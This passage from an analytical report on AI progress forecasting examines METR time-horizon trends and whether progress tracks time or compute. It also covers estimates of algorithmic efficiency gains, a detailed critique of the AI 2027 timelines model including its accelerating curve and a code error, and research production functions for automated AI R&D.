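METR's suite reached its limit before it could provide such a test. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Telling the curves apart requires horizons well above that level, and estimates of those horizons had come to depend mostly on extrapolating the success curve.

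On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence that progress on tasks a computer can check has not yet plateaued, though it could later. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

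A separate METR study from the same month, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. If that contribution keeps growing, it favours a curve with shortening doubling times. But two straight lines, the second steeper, would also fit a single increase in speed. The index also covers only one company and does not measure task length.

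In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite lesson from OpenAI's figures on its internal work. The length of task that OpenAI's AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence about the long-run shape of growth, but better evidence that horizons measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks can exceed those in ordinary research work.

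## Forecasts that disagree on whether progress follows time or compute

Every curve in the dispute over METR's data plots progress against release date. Extending one means assuming that whatever has driven progress since 2019 will continue at the same pace. Compute is one likely driver, and nobody knows whether companies can keep multiplying it as fast as they have. If compute growth slows, a forecast based on time and one based on compute will give different dates, even though both fit the past equally well.

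Statisticians call this an identification problem. Compute, algorithms and time horizons have all grown at fairly steady exponential rates since 2019, so there are few cases in which one grew without the others. Ho and colleagues, who built the common scale for benchmarks, describe the same difficulty in separating the effects of larger training runs from those of better algorithms.

### Three rules that fit the same past

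Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute has grown fourfold a year for both training and research, and that the leading time horizon has doubled every six months to reach two hours today. Both have doubled twice a year. One forecaster thinks the horizon will keep doubling every six months regardless of compute. Another thinks it doubles whenever compute doubles. A third attributes one of the two yearly doublings to compute and the other to algorithms that improve with time.

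All three rules fit the past exactly, and they give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing fourfold a year. Suppose instead that compute growth slows from two doublings a year to one.

| What the horizon follows | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 hours | 32 hours | 128 hours | 3.2 |
| Half time, half compute | 5.7 hours | 16 hours | 45 hours | 4.3 |
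| Compute | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 6.4 |

More data from before the slowdown would not have narrowed this range. Data from the first year after it would help little, because the largest gap is then only twofold, about the size of METR's usual measurement error.

### A forecast in which compute drives everything

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a rule that ties horizons to compute. They start with effective compute:

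time horizon = F(A × C).

C is training compute, A is the multiplier for better algorithms, and F is some smooth function. The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant λ sets how much adding experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The equation adapts a standard economic model of innovation, with experimental compute in place of researchers.

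Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows steadily, this ratio settles at the point where its top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, it follows that

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too, which makes F a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

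This result depends heavily on the equation for A. The equation has no term for research labour, human or AI, so extra labour cannot improve algorithms without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Their forecast would stop applying if one began. The equation also rules out algorithms improving at a constant rate simply because time passes, because the growth rate of A falls towards zero if experimental compute stops growing.

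An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff has grown much more slowly than compute. AI researchers could multiply much faster than human staff, so the appendix provides little evidence about what would happen if AI took over the work.

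### What two model families can test

Whitfill and colleagues checked their theory's claim that γ is constant. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting log horizon against log compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope in both. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

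A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points when each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla law raised the explained variation to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

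This is reasonable evidence about F, although it comes from only two families. It does not show that compute drives algorithmic progress, because algorithms are fixed within a family, and the same straight line would appear there if algorithms improved with time instead. Whitfill and colleagues note that the test cannot separate their model from others with a constant γ. A forecaster who thinks algorithms improve with time can keep the first equation and the same γ, and give A a constant growth rate. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 26%, roughly half the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues predict.

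### How long the delays could be

To derive dates from the theory, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future years, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

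A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. A one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by only two years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after 2028.

The last figure is sensitive to the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed F to curve, it fitted the two families slightly better, explaining 97% of the variation, and the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Even people who agree that compute drives progress could therefore differ by five years, depending on whether they fit a straight line or a slight curve to the same 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, which seems right given that it rests on one company's spending plans.

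### One multiplier for every scale

The rule that follows compute and the rule that splits the credit both use effective compute. Using this measure assumes that better algorithms or data shift the whole line to the left without changing its slope, on a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute that Anson Ho presents in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the line becomes steeper instead, large training runs gain more than small ones, and no single number describes the improvement.

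Researchers who assume parallel lines have tried to estimate how fast the multiplier grows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found for language models up to 2023 with two others, of six months and seven and a half months. The seven-and-a-half-month figure is for the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them, so the agreement among the three is weaker support than it looks.

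Other estimates are much higher. The benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues gives a central figure of sixfold a year. They assume

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They took k from three generations of Llama models and found an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. But k is in an exponent, so small errors matter a great deal. Llama 2 alone gives k = 0.20 and about fourfold progress, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

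*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures algorithmic progress without estimating k. It takes a score on an index of benchmarks, finds the least compute any model has needed to reach it, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Over a range of scores, the median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, with rates for individual scores running from twofold to 30,000-fold. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold.

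A critic in the comments on the full post blamed two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Removing both lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Still, Grok 3 shows how differences between developers can be mistaken for progress over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later with a similar score and, by Epoch's estimate, far less compute, because its developer used different methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods particular to each developer can change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold, while improvements shared across the field reduced it only 7.5-fold.

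| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, language models to 2023 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scale | Capability at the frontier | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, by judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, by judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

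Some of the disagreement comes from noisy data and some from what the estimates cover, since the highest ones include later stages of training such as learning to reason. But much of it comes from measuring different quantities. MIRI measures how little compute developers need to reach a capability that already exists, while forecasting the frontier requires knowing how much more a fixed amount of compute will achieve. These quantities would be equal if the lines were parallel and methods were equally good everywhere.

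A developer can catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute. That counts as a roughly 33-fold reduction in compute for a developer catching up, but the small model could not have existed without the large one, so distillation does little to advance the frontier. A forecaster who puts MIRI's figure into a model of effective compute would probably get dates that are too early.

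### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the lines are parallel. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Combined, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

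They then compared the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all modern language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. At one level of loss the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower, harder level it needed 29 times less. The reason is that its loss falls along a steeper power law. If the reducible part of the loss is proportional to C^(−x), with a larger exponent x for the new architecture, then

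compute saved ∝ C^(x_new/x_old − 1).

With equal exponents, the saving is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 1.4 times the old one, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving 16 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold saving in compute, the Chinchilla balance of data and parameters for 3.7-fold, and all the improvements that work equally well at every scale for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360-fold. On this account, most of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from two ideas that saved more compute each year because training runs grew.

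The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts gains 63% a year in efficiency over the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

The choice between time and compute therefore also arises within the multiplier. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the growth in A would stop when compute stopped growing, so a forecast that projects compute carefully but lets A grow threefold a year would not fully account for a slowdown. By their figures, the part of A that works at every scale grew only about 9% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both this slow rate and a conventional one of 2.7-fold a year in a pooled estimate. The average combines two different accounts of progress, so it is hard to say what it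 would predict if compute stalled.

A serious weakness in the evidence for scale dependence is that the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the curves have to be extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. LSTMs might also scale better if tuned as thoroughly as Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in exponents by 25%, the two large changes still explained most of the gain. But they ran no experiments on data quality, which Anson Ho thinks may explain most of the recent progress.

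There is some evidence on the other side. Ho and colleagues studied language models up to 2023, allowed the exponents to change over the years, and found a negligible effect. But they used published results, in which later models usually had more compute, so a steeper line would have been hard to distinguish from a larger constant saving. A direct comparison of architectures is better evidence, even at a small scale.

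Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, go further and say that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that a single multiplier is the wrong form. This seems too strong for such a long extrapolation. They offer an extreme alternative, using T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose A and T are both 100. Both this formula and the usual A × T then give a capability of 10,000. If better algorithms raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 100, the usual formula gives 100,000, but this one still gives 10,000. The new algorithms have no effect until someone builds a computer large enough to use them.

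Whether progress follows time or compute matters little while compute grows steadily. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which uses a single multiplier, argues that steeper scaling would not change its conclusions because it is equivalent to rescaling one of the model's growth rates. A forecaster who expects past compute growth to continue can make the same argument.

### What a slowdown or a larger experiment would reveal

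Epoch AI may have provided a partial test in February 2026, when it observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is evidence against any rule tied to training compute alone. It is less of a problem for Whitfill and colleagues, because they also count compute used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. With λ/β near 1, Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that horizons will grow about half as fast if training compute stalls while experimental compute keeps growing. A proper test would therefore need figures for both kinds of compute, which AI companies rarely publish.

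If total compute growth halved and horizons stayed on their old trend for two or three years, that would be strong evidence against the compute rule. A matching slowdown in horizons would be harder to interpret, because companies short of money for chips would probably also hire fewer researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because its runs kept getting larger. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might find ways to make better use of small runs, and progress could recover after an initial slump.

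Controlled experiments could settle the shape of the multiplier sooner. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which the developers test each proposed change on a series of increasingly large models and calculate how many times more compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. If this ratio is the same at every size, a single multiplier is adequate for that change, whereas a rising ratio means the change is worth more at scale. They also train the small models under the same data shortage as the final one, since otherwise the trend would not carry over. Repeating the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers this way, with runs thousands of times larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues, would show whether the difference in exponents persists.

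Such experiments measure the value of algorithms that already exist. To learn how much compute researchers need to find new ones, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. They expect this to be expensive and suggest asking research managers as a cheaper substitute.

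## The AI 2027 timelines model and its faster-than-exponential curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which a leading company automates its coding in early 2027 and AI far more capable than any person follows about a year later. In *Timelines Forecast*, one of the story's five appendices, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain why they thought the 2027 date was plausible. Like METR, they extend the trend in time horizons, but they also allow that each doubling may take less time than the one before.

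### From a 15-minute horizon to a superhuman coder

The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its compute.

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one extends the 80% time horizon until it reaches a threshold. Its main inputs are in the table below, where a year means 2,000 working hours.

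| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon needed, according to Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed, according to Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |

The 15-minute figure is METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The first doubling time is a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025 and the three and a half months it found for 2024 onwards. Lifland thought an AI able to do six months of real work could automate large coding projects. He raised the threshold to 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were not the best experts.

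The model also includes some structural uncertainty. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to one on which each takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the model, AI also speeds up research as it improves, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially. Lifland's inputs gave a median date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

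### Why the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months

The curve whose doublings shrink by 10%, the "10% curve" for short, has a property that is easy to miss in a verbal description. Let T be the first doubling time and r the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, which is 0.9. The first n doublings take

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r).

As n increases, r^n falls towards zero, so the total can never exceed

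T / (1 − r) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months. If H₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

which becomes infinite at t = 45, around the start of 2029. Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects that date. Beyond it, the formula stops making sense. When titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, asked it for the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

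The next table shows how long each curve takes to reach a threshold if AI does not speed up research. Ten work-years is 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes and 52.1 doublings from 15 nanoseconds.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Exponential | 10% curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 work-months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 work-years | 73 months | 37 months |
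| 15 minutes | 1,200 work-years | 104 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 work-years | 234 months | 45 months |

Making an AI's starting time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays its arrival by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by eight months on the 10% curve. A Reddit user found something similar by entering a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the published code. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median, which also reflects the slower curves, moved to 2035.

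People disagree about the time horizon an AI would need to automate coding, and Lifland's 80% interval for it runs from one month to 1,200 years. Across that range, the forecast date varies by more than five years under the exponential and by 13 months under the 10% curve. Choosing the 10% curve therefore removes most of the effect of an input about which Lifland was extremely uncertain. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project wrote that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AI that can automate coding. If none does, the 10% curve still forecasts automation in month 45, because its horizon becomes infinite then, whereas the exponential never does.

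### Where the 10% came from

titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the simulations varied the first doubling time but kept the 10% fixed, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model. Without research speed-ups, the curve reaches 10 work-years in 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time, and in 28 months if each takes 15% less. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months and 30 months respectively.

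In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, Lifland said that they had set the number at a value that seemed "roughly reasonable". He had already given it a distribution in a May 2025 update to the model, and the median moved by only one month. This makes the omission look less serious than titotal suggested, at least for the median. A distribution centred near 10% produces both earlier and later dates, which partly cancel out. However, every accelerating run still follows the same type of curve, which ends in an infinite horizon.

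titotal's next test dealt with the type of curve. It compared two formulas, each with three numbers fitted to METR's data. One was the model's own formula without research speed-ups, and its best fit had a first doubling of 4.6 months and an 8.4% reduction each time, close to what Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", also speeds up, but gradually and without ever becoming infinite. The difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, however, the model's formula gives an infinite horizon and quadexp gives a few months, which is the same difficulty that the later four-curve reanalysis of METR's data ran into.

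titotal then drew six curves that a forecaster could defend by choosing which data to trust, and endorsed none of them.

| Assumption about growth | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The 10% curve with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the rate of 2024 and 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
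| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Mid-2026 has passed without any published measurement near 1.5 months, which counts against the two fastest curves. But this is weak evidence about the 10% curve without speed-ups, because the speed-ups in titotal's version came from an equation that turned out to contain a mistake. Without them, ten months of growth from April 2025 gives an 80% horizon of 70 minutes on the exponential and 78 minutes on the 10% curve. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released at that point, was also about 70 minutes, but its alternative analyses gave results both well below and well above these figures, so the measurement can't separate the two curves. By April 2027 the exponential would reach 10 hours and the 10% curve 38 hours, a gap large enough for METR to detect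 if it has suitable tasks.

### A ceiling that the tests could not reach

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other model, called "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, which they considered about as well as the best human could do. The model then adds the time needed for longer tasks, larger codebases, work without clear feedback and several other improvements. Lifland's median estimates for the steps other than longer tasks add up to 24.5 months. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed its own estimates to the model, expected most of the steps to take longer. Its median forecast was 2032, compared with Lifland's 2028.

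The shape of the horizon curve matters less in this model because every step takes a set amount of time. But predicting when AI will reach a score of 1.5 also requires a curve, and Lifland and Jurkovic chose a logistic one. They used a normal distribution for its maximum, centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Moving the maximum by 0.25 in either direction moved the date by about half a year, and they concluded that the choice of maximum didn't change the forecast much.

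titotal pointed out that this test could not have found a problem. Maximum scores of 1.75 and 2.25 are both above 1.5, so the curve always gets there. With a maximum of 1.4 it never does, and the forecast changes from a date in 2026 to no date at all. The distribution itself gives only about a 2% chance to a maximum below 1.5.

The choice of 2.0 was also rather high. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of RE-Bench's seven tasks. They cite estimates of the highest achievable score on each of the seven, and these average 1.67. That is still above 1.5, but it is outside the range they tested, and a logistic curve with a maximum of 1.67 is nearly flat at 1.5.

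When titotal fitted the maximum score to the data, the curve levelled off near the best score AI had already achieved. Lifland replied that this was clearly wrong, since METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and higher scores are possible. He is right that knowledge of the tasks is a better guide here than a curve fitted to a few early scores. That justifies estimating the maximum by judgement, but the test still did not show how much depended on the maximum.

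The simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster entered by hand, not the fitted curve. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up included these ranges, as titotal acknowledged after first missing them, but did not make clear that they replaced the calculated date. Lifland later agreed that the RE-Bench step was largely a product of time pressure, and he and his colleagues dropped it from their next model.

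### Why horizons might become infinite

titotal thought that an infinite time horizon made no sense, because a person with enough time could accomplish almost anything. Lifland and his colleagues answered that a horizon compares AI with people. They measure a task by how long a capable person takes to do it, and they count an AI as successful only if it is at least as fast and economical as that person. On this definition, they could use the argument that Kwa and colleagues had accepted, in which an AI that outdoes people at every length of task has an infinite horizon and exponential growth can never get it there.

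This seems a good answer to the claim that infinity is meaningless, though the argument depends on the details of the measurement. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted in April 2025 that METR grades AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than people. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite even if it outperforms everyone. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the related problem that METR's times come only from people who finished the task. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and does it in an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of such tasks is far better than almost everyone, yet it would have a 50% horizon of less than an hour. Lifland agreed that the definition has odd results like this.

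They also argue that planning, dividing up a project, and noticing and correcting mistakes are useful in nearly every long task, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that can do a 100-year task may therefore need few new skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from one minute to five could require many. Under the 10% rule, going from a one-week task to a one-year task is about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted that the argument about skills was true of language models, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks.

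titotal also asked what could cause such rapid improvement near the end of the curve. Even before any research speed-up, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. A company can't add much compute, data or staff in that time. This is a strong objection to taking the last few months of the curve literally. It has less force at shorter horizons, but by the 10-year threshold each doubling already takes only three and a half weeks.

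Both arguments concern the long run. Quadexp never reaches infinity, so it would eventually be wrong if they are correct, but it could still be the better guide for the next ten years. Lifland accepts that the case for acceleration is stronger for long tasks. In the May 2025 update he allowed the acceleration to start later, with a 25% chance that it had already begun and about a 90% chance that it would begin at some point. This moved the median back by five months. He later estimated how hard successive doublings would be, before working out what his answers implied. His estimates suggested that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones.

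Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as justifiably put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland called the dependence on intuition "an unavoidable problem" until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend. The authors' reply therefore supports giving some probability to accelerating curves, and they say there that 45% was too low. It gives much less support to an infinite horizon within four years.

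### Does moving the whole curve solve the problem?

The AI 2027 team responded to the 15-nanosecond test by arguing that the time needed for the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This moves the whole curve to the right.

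The arithmetic supports them. Going back from 15 minutes, the previous doubling took 4.5/0.9 = 5 months, the one before that 5.6 months, and so on. There are 35.8 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes, and together they take

45 × (0.9^(−35.8) − 1) ≈ 1,910 months,

or about 159 years. At 15 nanoseconds a single doubling takes 16 years. The horizon then becomes infinite after about 163 years instead of 45 months, which removes the absurd result.

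Suppose, more realistically, that the true starting horizon is 7.5 minutes instead of 15. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the 10% curve reaches 10 work-years less than a month later than it would from 15 minutes. If the whole curve shifts to the right instead, it reaches 10 work-years five months later.

The correct answer depends on why the figure is 7.5 minutes. If AI is less capable than METR thought and still on the slower part of the curve, moving the curve makes sense. But METR may instead have overestimated how long every task takes people by a factor of two. All past horizons would then also be half as long, and the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months, so moving the curve would contradict the data. The delay of less than a month would be right for anyone who still accepted the 10% rule. titotal criticised the model for fixing the starting horizon at 15 minutes,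 and its authors replied that varying it would make little difference. That is true on the 10% curve, but on the exponential each halving of the starting horizon adds 4.5 months to the forecast.

Moving the curve does not change Lifland and Jurkovic's published forecast, because it started from 15 minutes with the doubling time they believed in. The horizon still becomes infinite after 45 months, and raising the threshold from 10 years to 1,200 still adds only four months. Their reply shows that titotal's nanosecond example used the curve in a way they would not, but it gives no evidence for the 10% figure or for choosing this curve over others that speed up.

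### The poor fit to the past and the mistake behind it

As another test, titotal ran the model backwards. The result was that AI's help with research made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. With the speed-ups included, the 10% curve also matched METR's past horizons poorly.

The cause turned out to be a mistake in the code. The model used a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which in Lifland's version rose from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate the part above 1, so that AI's contribution would grow from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the multiplier should have been

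1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The code interpolated the whole multiplier, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 at the halfway point. The same equation gave a multiplier below 1 when run backwards in time, which would imply that the weaker AI of earlier years slowed research.

Correcting this moved Lifland's median by about nine months. It also made the 10% curve fit the past much better and the exponential fit worse, because doubling every 4.5 months is faster than the long-run trend. The authors say the good fit was partly luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They also say their belief in eventual acceleration doesn't depend much on past data, in which case the improved fit can't add much support to it.

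The May 2025 update had already moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting the problems both critics found moved it to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The largest single change came from how the model treated research rather than from the shape of the horizon curve. The original version assumed that AI that doubles the speed of research also doubles the speed of progress. Changing the equation to allow for diminishing returns to research, as Davidson's model does, moved the median by 13 months, while replacing the fixed 10% with a distribution moved it by one month.

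### Is a weak model better than judgement alone?

The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but they and titotal disagreed about whether the forecast should have been published in that form. titotal did not object to what the critique called "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but did object to presenting one as rigorous research, especially when readers were basing life decisions on it. A model should have either a strong conceptual basis or a record of matching data before anyone relies on it, and titotal thought this one had neither.

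Lifland considered the AI 2027 timelines model the least bad one available. He thinks people can't avoid acting on some estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, will either allow for the possibility that AI transforms the profession soon or act as if it won't. If judgement is unavoidable, he would rather combine it with a model than use it alone.

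In the forum comments on titotal's post, Ben West asked which less shoddy model he was supposed to base his decisions on. Gregory Lewis answered that a reader could consider a wide range of models, including ones in which progress stalls, and give the AI 2027 model very little weight. Another commenter, JWS, argued that a bad model can be worse than none. One of JWS's examples was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify spending cuts before other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet.

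titotal's own advice was to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed, but thought it hard to choose such plans without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are. Another commenter, Arepo, distinguished between two uses of the forecast. It might be enough to show that nobody should dismiss 2027 out of hand, and still be far too weak to justify moving a large share of charitable money towards preparing for that year.

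Arepo's distinction seems right. Unaided judgement supplied the 10%, the weights on the curves and the threshold, so the model could not be much more reliable than those guesses. But it let people see the consequences of those guesses. titotal could find the mistake in the research multiplier because the code was public, and Lifland could then calculate that it had shifted the forecast by nine months. Nobody can correct an intuition about 2027 that precisely. The benefit is greatest for people who examine the assumptions, but most readers of AI 2027 saw only a story and some charts.

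One of those charts did not come from the model, so comparing data with it did not test the forecast. It showed a horizon curve in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, and two of the story's writers shared it with new METR results as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland confirmed that the chart was only meant to give a rough sense of the model, and the forecasters later found that the code behind it also contained an error. The curve was near the edge of what the simulations had produced. A typical simulation predicted shorter horizons for 2025, so the forecasters argue that the chart made the new results look less favourable to them than they were.

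The forecasters never agreed on a date. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives FutureSearch's overall median as 2033, while Jurkovic's was 2028 and Lifland's 2030. In December 2025 the authors added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and at the end of that month released a new model to replace it.

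## Estimates of whether AI labour can replace research compute

Correcting the AI 2027 forecast's assumption about how much progress extra research produces changed the forecast more than any other correction. Any forecast in which AI speeds up its own development needs such an assumption. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that once AI can do research at expert level, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on today's chips. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and the supply of compute would not grow with the number of researchers. How much progress speeds up depends on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

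### Labour and compute in one equation

Economists study this with a research production function, an equation that turns research inputs into progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of algorithms, K is the compute used for research and L is labour, whether human or AI. F combines the two inputs into research effort. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. θ only sets the scale. For F, Whitfill and Wu use a standard form with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

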